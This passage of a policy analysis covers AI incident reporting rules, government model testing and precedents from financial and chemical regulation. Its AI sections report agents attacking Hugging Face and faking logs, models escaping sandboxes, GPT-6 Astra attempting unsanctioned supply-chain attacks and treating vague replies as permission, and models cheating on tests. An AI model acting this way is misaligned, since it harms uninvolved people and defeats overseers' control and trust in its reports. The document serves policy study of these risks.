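If the attack had been reportable in both states and both reporting periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its own agents' role, reports would have been due in New York by 23 July and in California by 4 August. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, before either period would have started.

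When the reporting period starts can therefore matter more than how long it lasts. If the irregular activity in May had given OpenAI good reason to believe that a reportable incident had occurred, New York's 72 hours would have run out weeks before the attack. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when is still an open question.

A stricter law could start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer *should* have known about an incident. This would stop a company from gaining time by monitoring its models badly. But it would also lead to disputes influenced by hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after an attack may have been one of hundreds at the time.

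Requiring developers to monitor their models would address the problem more directly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that reports can be accurate only if companies are equipped to detect the events they must report. Under OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53, a developer that failed to monitor would break the law even if it never discovered an incident.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that speed is essential in most cases. They suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first, then a full account once it has the situation under control. California already allows amended reports. Reporting in two stages seems a good approach for officials who want to learn from an incident, but victims need to hear much sooner, and SB 53's incident rules do not require a developer to warn them.

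### How wide the definition should be

Two other events help show what different definitions would catch. KQED reports that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet.

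Arnold and Llerena think developers should at least report model theft and loss of control, even when no harm results. They would prefer a broader definition that also covers unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. OpenAI's amendment falls somewhere between the two. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposes monitoring only for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The table is based on the assumption that developers would have to report such conduct as well as monitor for it.

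| Event | Current state definition | Theft or loss of control, even without harm | OpenAI's category | Arnold and Llerena's broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox escape and GitHub post | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Mythos going further than its test required | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |
| Theft of weights by outsiders, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No | Yes |

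OpenAI's category would cover a repeat of the incident that embarrassed the company, but not most near misses. If a model escaped its sandbox but had not yet attacked anyone, the escape would probably not qualify. That would be an excellent time to report for safety purposes, because the company would know that its sandbox had failed and nobody else would have been harmed.

The broad definition could bring officials a great many reports if it covered every deception. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding, from a few months before the attack, that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model, asked to update a web app, instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. The current laws at least exclude cases like this by requiring materially increased risk.

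Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad reporting criteria in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, reviewing the reports regularly and then revising the criteria. California did something like this with its data-breach law, which legislators have widened several times in response to new threats.

SB 53 starts with narrow incident categories but makes them hard to revise. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The law's reporting section, as published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES make regulations that accept equivalent federal rules, but not regulations that add new kinds of incident. Changing the categories therefore takes another bill, and one may be coming. *California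 lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at an oversight hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills in the next session.

Reporting rules that start narrow also have to produce some reports, or officials will have nothing to review when they decide how to widen them. California's categories mostly require deaths or injuries, so the state could wait years for its first useful case, and a disaster large enough to qualify would be in the news anyway.

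Noise is also easier to manage in AI than in medicine, because only a few companies train frontier models, while medical reports can come from millions of patients and doctors. AI companies could report the most serious incidents within days and put lesser failures and near misses in a periodic summary, grouped by type. Arnold and Llerena think the state laws require so little in each report that the laws could cover a wider range of events. They also favour periodic reports, which evaluators such as METR say save time and avoid rushed assessments before a release. Companies could combine and anonymise these reports, so that the law does not punish them for uncovering problems.

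### What officials can do with a report

SB 53 requires so little in an incident report that a developer could comply with a single paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report would leave out about the attack on Hugging Face: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, and what the company would change before restarting the tests.

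Cal OES must review each developer's report, but the law's reporting section gives it no power to demand documents or question staff. Attorney General Rob Bonta has more power, and at the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its incidents and cybersecurity risks, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI had acknowledged its role ten weeks earlier.

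The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, had good access to some evidence but accepted tight limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report, though informative about the agents, contains very little about the company.

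In aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American accidents independently of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can compel evidence, decides for itself which questions to pursue, and publishes the probable cause of each accident with recommendations. It does not impose penalties, and people suing for damages cannot use its accident reports as evidence. An equivalent body for AI could have examined what OpenAI knew in May and why the testing continued.

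Air accident investigators can use standard flight recorders built to survive a crash, but an AI investigator would have to rely on logs that the developer designed and keeps on its own computers. In this case the agents had faked some of the logs. An investigating body would probably need rules on what developers must record, and on storing those records where the models cannot alter them.

### Getting people to report

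Incidents can go unreported even when reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect better results where companies and officials share an interest in fixing a problem, or where the law protects people who report it.

Aviation offers such protection for near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, so nobody has to admit a mistake directly to the FAA. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

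A similar system could work well for AI engineers, who may notice a near miss that their employer would rather not discuss. SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower, covering employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. The law also lets any member of the public report an incident, so Hugging Face could have tried to file a report itself, but Cal OES does not have to review public reports.

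Immunity is harder to justify for the companies. A pilot's mistake may stay secret unless the pilot reports it, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own. A company would also have less reason to prevent the next attack if it knew that filing promptly would spare it all consequences. A reasonable compromise would reduce state penalties for a developer that reports early and honestly, but still let victims sue.

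Companies may also speak more freely if their reports stay confidential. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, though Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal officials and other state agencies. But confidentiality limits public discussion, which Arnold and Llerena think greatly improved understanding of the attack because academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its rivals examined the published facts and asked better questions. A state could keep the first report confidential and publish an edited account once the company has fixed the weakness.

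Mandatory reporting would also be fairer to companies that are already open, because a developer that volunteers details currently attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

Cal OES does not appear to have published any count of the incident reports it has received. At the August hearing Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The office must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027. A total of zero could mean that no incident met the definition, that developers failed to notice one that did, or that they decided not to report it.

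## What state testing adds to company reports

An official who receives a company's safety report can check that it is complete and compare it with the last one, but somebody has to run the model to find out whether the report's claims are true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to behave as its developer intends. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about one task in 1,600 compared with one in 740. An official could check that arithmetic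 but could not tell whether the model was more likely to misbehave on other kinds of task. UK AISI tested a different kind of task, on which Astra did worse than Sol.

### How a testing body works

Testers first have to get the model, preferably before its release and in a form that customers never see. For the work on Astra, OpenAI gave UK AISI a version that showed the model's full written reasoning and ran without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

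They then choose the tasks. A fixed set makes it possible to compare models, and UK AISI has one with 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. It also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, which can make them look more skilled than they are. It has also found that the usual limits on computing during a test lead testers to underestimate what a model can do.

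A company can truthfully report that its product refuses to help hackers, but officials also need to know what the model can do if those refusals fail. Testers run the model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for somebody who stole the weights or got past the protections. They also test how hard the safeguards are to defeat. By December 2025, the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, but they could still get around the protections of every system they tested.

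Finally, the testers compare their results with the developer's claims and report any difference to someone who can act on it, who may be the developer itself. In July 2025 CAISI's experts looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two they found that were new to the company. In some circumstances an attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were harmless, and saw the danger only when they combined ordinary computer security with knowledge of how AI agents fail. Officials could not have learned of these flaws from OpenAI's documents, because OpenAI did not know about them.

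### Astra's behaviour outside its instructions

UK AISI's test of Astra looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people download and rely on. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe using an AI model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model had a hard hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people it dealt with, so nobody could be hurt.

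The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. They studied more closely the ten scenarios that had most often produced bad behaviour in early trials, and used the other 90 to see how common it was across a wider range. Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, Sol in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of scenarios. These figures may all be too low, because some runs ended while the model was still working on an earlier stage.

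In the ten scenarios chosen for closer study, Astra reached this stage of an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in these scenarios. The only reply was a standard automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

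OpenAI's claim and UK AISI's result can both be true. A model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a difficult hacking exercise, and an official who saw only the average would miss the more dangerous case. OpenAI disclosed the problem in its system card, which included results from an early version of UK AISI's test. Six days after the release, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. But OpenAI could publish the finding only because outside testers had designed a test for it.

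The main weakness of the experiment is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. It often questioned whether its surroundings were real, apparently more than the older models did, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues accept that suspicion of a simulation might explain part of the increase, but they remain concerned because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence of fakery was wrong. In one run it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. UK AISI concluded that it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). That seems right. The 29% figure is good evidence that the behaviour can occur, but a poor estimate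 of how often customers would see it, especially with OpenAI's classifiers active.

### Comparisons that no single company can make

Each developer reports on its own models using its own tests, whereas a state tester can give every company's model the same tasks. In spring 2026, UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of its expert-level hacking tasks on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap is probably too small to rank the two models, but the comparison was useful when the White House was asking Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. An official who relied on Anthropic's account might have thought Mythos was uniquely dangerous, when OpenAI's model was about as capable within weeks.

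UK AISI has also measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 it reported that recent open-weight models could hack about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Developers would normally have no reason to calculate this gap, which is close to the "policymaking runway" that NTIA wanted officials to track.

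UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost an estimated $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

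OpenAI had already declared that GPT-6 Astra could break into many well-protected systems without human guidance, so this test mostly confirmed a company's claim. That confirmation helps a government decide how much to spend on defence. But a set-up mistake by UK AISI started the models further inside the network than intended, though still without passwords. The safeguards were also off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a good security team.

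Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before UK AISI published them at the start of December, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The cyber security centre used them to urge organisations to disconnect systems that did not need the internet and to reassess their defences. UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had also warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's means of controlling it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). These responses were quick for a government, but GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks when UK AISI published the findings.

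### When testing causes an incident

State testing can also do harm. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI disclosed that it had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and that agents took unauthorised action in ten of those runs. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than the preview, and two from Sol. According to UK AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 on people who had nothing to do with the test.

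UK AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to let them download tools and work more like human attackers, so they did not have to escape from anything. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but not what they could do online. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled classifiers.

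UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account and changed its security. It also used what it had learned to design the test of Astra, this time in a simulation. But the incident adversely affected strangers who had not agreed to take part. A government needs to hold its testing team to the same standards of containment and disclosure as companies. The American incident laws would not do this, because they apply only to developers.

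### Who can demand access

CAISI and UK AISI tested all these closed models because the companies let them. A House of Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training or tests, and delay or forbid a release. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

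Engineers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them, which is a reason to keep testing separate from enforcement. Voluntary cooperation has also produced better access than a badly written law might. OpenAI let UK AISI read Astra's reasoning and switch off its classifiers, while a statute that required "access" without defining it might let a company provide only the version it sells to the public. But under a voluntary arrangement, a company can refuse testing when it expects an embarrassing result, or agree so late that the tests finish after the release.

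The European Union has the strongest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies. It can request access through a programming interface or other means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 92 does not require every new model to pass a test before release.

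The Paypers' description of the role of New York's centre at Binghamton University includes no power to make a company hand over a model. The centre could test products on sale, as any customer can, and download open-weight models, but it would need a developer's cooperation to see anything unreleased. Open weights make access much easier for every government. For example, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

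### Deadlines and staff

A legal right to test is of little use without staff to do the testing. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, CAISI's compulsory evaluation would lapse if the office missed its deadline. Fatima Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concludes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

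Suppose CAISI had two teams, each evaluation took six weeks and the deadline was eight weeks. If five companies submitted models at the same time, CAISI would finish two evaluations before the deadline, and the other three companies could release their models unevaluated. Competitors often release models close together, so CAISI would be most likely to fall behind when it had the most models to evaluate.

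Khan suggests matching the budget to the number of evaluations, or giving an overloaded office a limited extension instead of letting models be released automatically. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects experts' salaries and secure facilities to strain that budget more than computing, because running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Anthropic has proposed a tougher system than OpenAI's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

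### Public or private evaluators

Governments could leave much of this work to private evaluators. California moved in this direction with its two laws of September 2026, on standards for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators in the principles for AI legislation he proposed in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Private firms can pay higher salaries than a government office, and using several avoids dependence on one institution's methods. They can also do serious technical work. Irregular, a private security-testing company, tested Astra on easy, medium and hard hacking challenges and found substantial improvements over Sol, though neither model solved a challenge at the highest level.

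The dispute is over whether evaluators can be independent of companies that choose them, pay them or control their access. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it was able to conduct. That isn't improper, but a firm that needs the same access next year has a reason to be polite. METR and Redwood accepted OpenAI's limits on what they could investigate after the attack on Hugging Face. A public registry can list qualified evaluators, but that doesn't by itself change who selects or pays them. A state could make evaluators less dependent on developers by charging developers a fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

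Khan questions whether America needs a private testing system. Governments usually license private assessors because there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. There aren't yet enough qualified private evaluators, so the government would have to help create them. Its own testers might be ready sooner, would not depend on developers for their pay, and could work more easily with classified information about weapons.

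Government testers also have ties to the industry. Much of the expertise is inside the AI companies, so an agency has to hire from them and may later lose staff to them. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. People already move between companies, policy groups and government. Of the contributors to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Dean Ball, who favours private verification, has since joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives companies' filings. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies, which could give industry's preferred tests the authority of a government finding. Khan proposes that the public body take technical advice from developers but publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself.

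With so few developers, the case for government testing is strongest for the most dangerous abilities, where classified knowledge matters and a mistake could be catastrophic. Private evaluators are better suited to routine checks on whether a company follows its own procedures, such as the audits Illinois will require. As the number of model versions grows, governments may need private help testing for dangerous abilities too, and Khan accepts that a mixed system could then make sense.

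## What happened when other regulators collected data first

Supporters of collecting data first predict that it will let governments act faster and more accurately later. AI regulation is too new to test that prediction, but financial regulation has a longer record. The 2008 crisis showed American officials how little they knew about finance outside ordinary banks, and Congress responded by ordering several new data collections.

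### What Congress ordered after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Office of Financial Research, a small body inside the Treasury, to find and fill gaps in the government's data. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* says officials had lacked information on short-term lending between financial firms. Much of this lending is done through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a borrower sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day. In 2019 the office began collecting data on repos that pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and guarantees the trade. The New York Fed uses the office's data to help calculate SOFR, the interest rate that replaced the discredited LIBOR. This was a real success, but it came nine years after the Act and had little to do with warning of a crisis. The office also has no power over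 banks or funds, and American Banker's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* describes its mission as "analytical, not regulatory".

Before 2008, hedge funds told the government little about what they owned or how much they had borrowed. Since 2012, their managers have had to report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a confidential form, Form PF. The largest managers must file within 60 days after each quarter ends. The SEC's *Private Funds Statistics* for early 2020 noted that staff were still finding and correcting filing errors.

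The third instrument was a set of databases called trade repositories. In 2008 nobody could say who owed what to whom through derivatives, which are private contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. American dealers began reporting some types of derivatives to repositories at the end of 2012. A few months later Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said his staff could not find the "London Whale" trades in their files. These widely reported trades had cost JPMorgan about $6 billion in 2012.

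Part of the problem was that different firms recorded the same company under different names. When Lehman Brothers collapsed, its trading partners struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed them. Regulators therefore agreed on a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company that trades. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* counts about 3.1 million codes issued worldwide by 2025, up from 2 million in 2021. A code is only an identifier, but officials can use it to join records from several banks, which later mattered in the case of Archegos.

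### Archegos and the positions nobody added up

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's private fortune. It bet on a few technology shares through total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank buys the shares, and the client puts down a deposit, receives any gain and pays any loss. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), an analysis by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, explains that if a bank asks for a 20% deposit, a client with €100 million can bet €500 million. A 20% fall in the shares then wipes out the client's €100 million.

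Archegos made similar bets with several banks, and each bank saw only the bets made with it. The stocks Archegos had bet on began to fall on 22 March 2021, and it defaulted on 26 March. The banks rushed to sell the stocks, which pushed prices down further. Together they lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Two of the post-2008 instruments should have revealed these bets, but neither covered them. Form PF did not apply to family offices, which are firms that manage one family's money. The American repositories did not yet cover swaps on single shares, because the SEC's reporting rules for them took effect only on 8 November 2021, more than 11 years after Dodd-Frank. Regulators had known about the gap. Tyler Gellasch, a former SEC official, called it "not secret" and "not new" in *Archegos debacle reveals hidden risk of banks’ lucrative swaps business*.

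European Union law, by contrast, required banks to report every derivative, so ESMA could later reconstruct Archegos's trades with eight banks. Archegos's exposure to these banks more than quadrupled between mid-January and mid-March 2021. Five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. Its position in one stock was almost twice the average daily trading volume, so nobody could sell it quickly without sharply lowering the price. ESMA could see all this even though British banks, which had handled most of the reported trades, had stopped filing to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit.

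But ESMA published this analysis in May 2022, 14 months after the default. It shows what a supervisor could have found but gives no example of one who found it in time. According to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, bank risk officers doubted that the data would prevent a repeat, partly because only supervisors, and not the banks that decided how large a deposit to demand, could see a client's combined positions. A supervisor who spotted the danger would have had to warn the banks or order them to demand a larger deposit.

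### Hedge funds and the Treasury market

A more dangerous gap in regulators' data was in the market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Hedge funds profit there from the "basis trade", in which a fund buys a Treasury and sells a future, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed now. If the future is slightly more expensive than the bond, the fund earns the difference. The difference is tiny, so the fund borrows heavily through repos. Suppose it buys $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money and earns 0.2% after interest. It makes $200,000, a 10% return on its own money. But if the bonds lose 2% of their value against the futures and the fund has to sell, it loses the full $2 million.

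In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to turn assets into cash, and Treasuries became hard to trade. Funds that held Treasuries lost about 7% on average that month, according to *Hedge Fund Trading and Funding During the March 2020 US Treasury Market* (2021). The US Federal Reserve calmed the market by buying huge amounts of Treasuries.

Form PF had recorded the build-up. Banegas, Monin and Petrasek (2021), in *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, used it to show that large funds' exposures had doubled in two years, to $1.45 trillion in bets on rising prices and $0.94 trillion in bets on falling ones. These funds' repo borrowing also roughly doubled, to $1.465 trillion. An attentive official could have seen most of that growth before the crash, but not what the funds were doing during it, because funds had 60 days to file and the latest forms in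 March 2020 described their positions at the end of December.

This left officials arguing about what had happened. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group, concluded that policymakers did not have enough information to determine who had sold. The Office of Financial Research (2020) doubted that stress in basis trades had made matters worse. Richter (2026), in *Biggest Borrowers & Lenders in the $13.5-Trillion Repo Market*, says that the market locked up when funds had to unwind those trades. The Fed could stop the panic by buying bonds, whoever was selling, but anyone who wanted to prevent the next panic needed to know who had caused this one, because limits on hedge funds would be pointless if it was somebody else.

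The largest gap was in repos that two firms arrange directly, without a clearing house. A council of regulators first recommended a permanent collection of data on these in 2016 (Office of Financial Research, 2024). The Office of Financial Research ran a pilot in 2022 and in May 2024 adopted a rule requiring daily reports. The largest dealers started filing that December. A second group was due to follow in April 2025, but the office gave it until the end of June (Office of Financial Research, 2025). The reports added more than $5 trillion of lending to the $7 trillion that officials could already see.

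The pilot may have influenced policy more than the full collection did. It covered only nine dealers, but it found that most of the Treasury-backed loans in its sample had no haircut, the extra margin of collateral that protects a lender if prices fall. In December 2023, before the permanent rule existed, the SEC ordered many Treasury trades and repos to move to clearing houses, which require that protection. The events of March 2020 would have pushed the SEC in that direction anyway, but the small, early sample still informed the restriction, much as Whittlestone and Clark hoped when they suggested starting with pilots.

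Officials can now see far more of this market, although estimates of the basis trade still vary. The Fed put it at about $830 billion in September 2025, double its previous peak, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *"Världens säkraste marknad" allt mer beroende av hedgefonder*. Morgan Stanley's figure a year later was $1.2 trillion, even after a 20% fall, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds sour on basis trade as Treasury selloff continues* (2026). The New York Fed has recently been asking about large funds' holdings, according to the same Reuters article. The data should make such early enquiries possible, though nobody has said publicly that it prompted this one.

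The office that collects the repo reports has shrunk. It had the equivalent of 189 full-time staff in 2025 and planned for 72 in 2026, including a cut from 29 to 10 in its data centre. It has also closed a platform where other regulators could analyse the data. Current and former employees told Government Executive (2026) that the data team was down to a few people. The SEC and CFTC adopted a more detailed Form PF in February 2024 and have postponed it four times, most recently to July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*. In April 2026 they proposed raising the threshold for a large hedge fund manager from $1.5 billion to $10 billion, as Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* reports. The agencies say they want to spare companies the cost of building systems for rules that may change.

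### Silicon Valley Bank and the findings nobody enforced

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposit money was above the government insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed it that morning.

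Fed examiners had been inside the bank for years and had a great deal of information. When it failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, triple the average for similar banks, as the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged in announcing its review of the failure. The review shows how slowly warnings led to anything:

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, which staff called "foundational", but left its satisfactory rating alone |
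| May 2022 | Told the bank that its risk management was "not effective" |
| July 2022 onwards | The bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Told the bank that its interest-rate modelling was "not reliable" |
| February 2023 | Staff briefed the Fed's board, naming the bank as an example of "significant safety and soundness risks" |
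| 10 March 2023 | The bank failed with an enforcement agreement still in draft after more than seven months' work |

Until late 2022, supervisors thought that interest rates posed no serious risk to the bank. One of their standard measures counted its deposits as stable because it did not separate large uninsured accounts from ordinary ones. But supervisors knew that the bank had failed its withdrawal tests, which broke a regulation. The Federal Reserve concludes that they should have demanded an immediate remedy instead of classifying the problem as "operational".

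Supervisors delayed because they wanted agreement among themselves and kept collecting more proof, which should trouble anyone who wants to gather evidence before acting. They had also recently rated the bank satisfactory and were reluctant to change that rating so soon. Staff told the review that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they dropped one planned enforcement action because they assumed policymakers would not support it. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, wanted a culture that let supervisors "act in the face of uncertainty".

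Critics dispute parts of this account. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects to the blame placed on a 2018 law that loosened the rules for medium-sized banks. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had plenty of tools but focused on the wrong things, so tougher rules would not fix the problem. The second criticism seems strong. Thirty-one open findings, on subjects from technology to internal audit, may have made it harder to notice the few that could make the bank fail, and more reporting would not have helped with that.

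The same problem appeared at other banks. The Federal Reserve notes that in 2011 its inspector general studied 35 banks that had failed in the previous three years and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time. Because the study covered only failed banks, it cannot show how often supervisors succeed. Those successes are also hard to see, since nobody writes a public report when an examiner persuades a bank to fix a problem quietly.

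### Toxic chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed a law that required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released, but set no limit on releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first national figures from this Toxics Release Inventory in 1989, with the companies' names attached.

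The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best precedent for collecting data first. Factories reported releasing more than a billion kilograms of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, and supporters of stronger law cited the figure repeatedly. In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to regulate their sources. The agency had set standards for only seven in the previous 20 years. Legislators had been arguing about toxic air for years and might have acted anyway, but they now had a figure that industry could not easily dispute, because it came from industry's own reports.

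Companies also responded without waiting for Congress. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell furthest then cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in about a decade, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the decline disclosure caused. The 1990 limits came into force during the same period, and the EPA ran a voluntary programme in which companies promised to cut 17 of the chemicals. Some of the reported decline may not be real, because a factory stops reporting a chemical when its use drops below a threshold, and its releases then count as zero. Lori Bennear estimated that this could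 explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' reports with air monitor readings and found that the large reported falls in lead and nitric acid did not match the readings. Disclosure very likely reduced pollution, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

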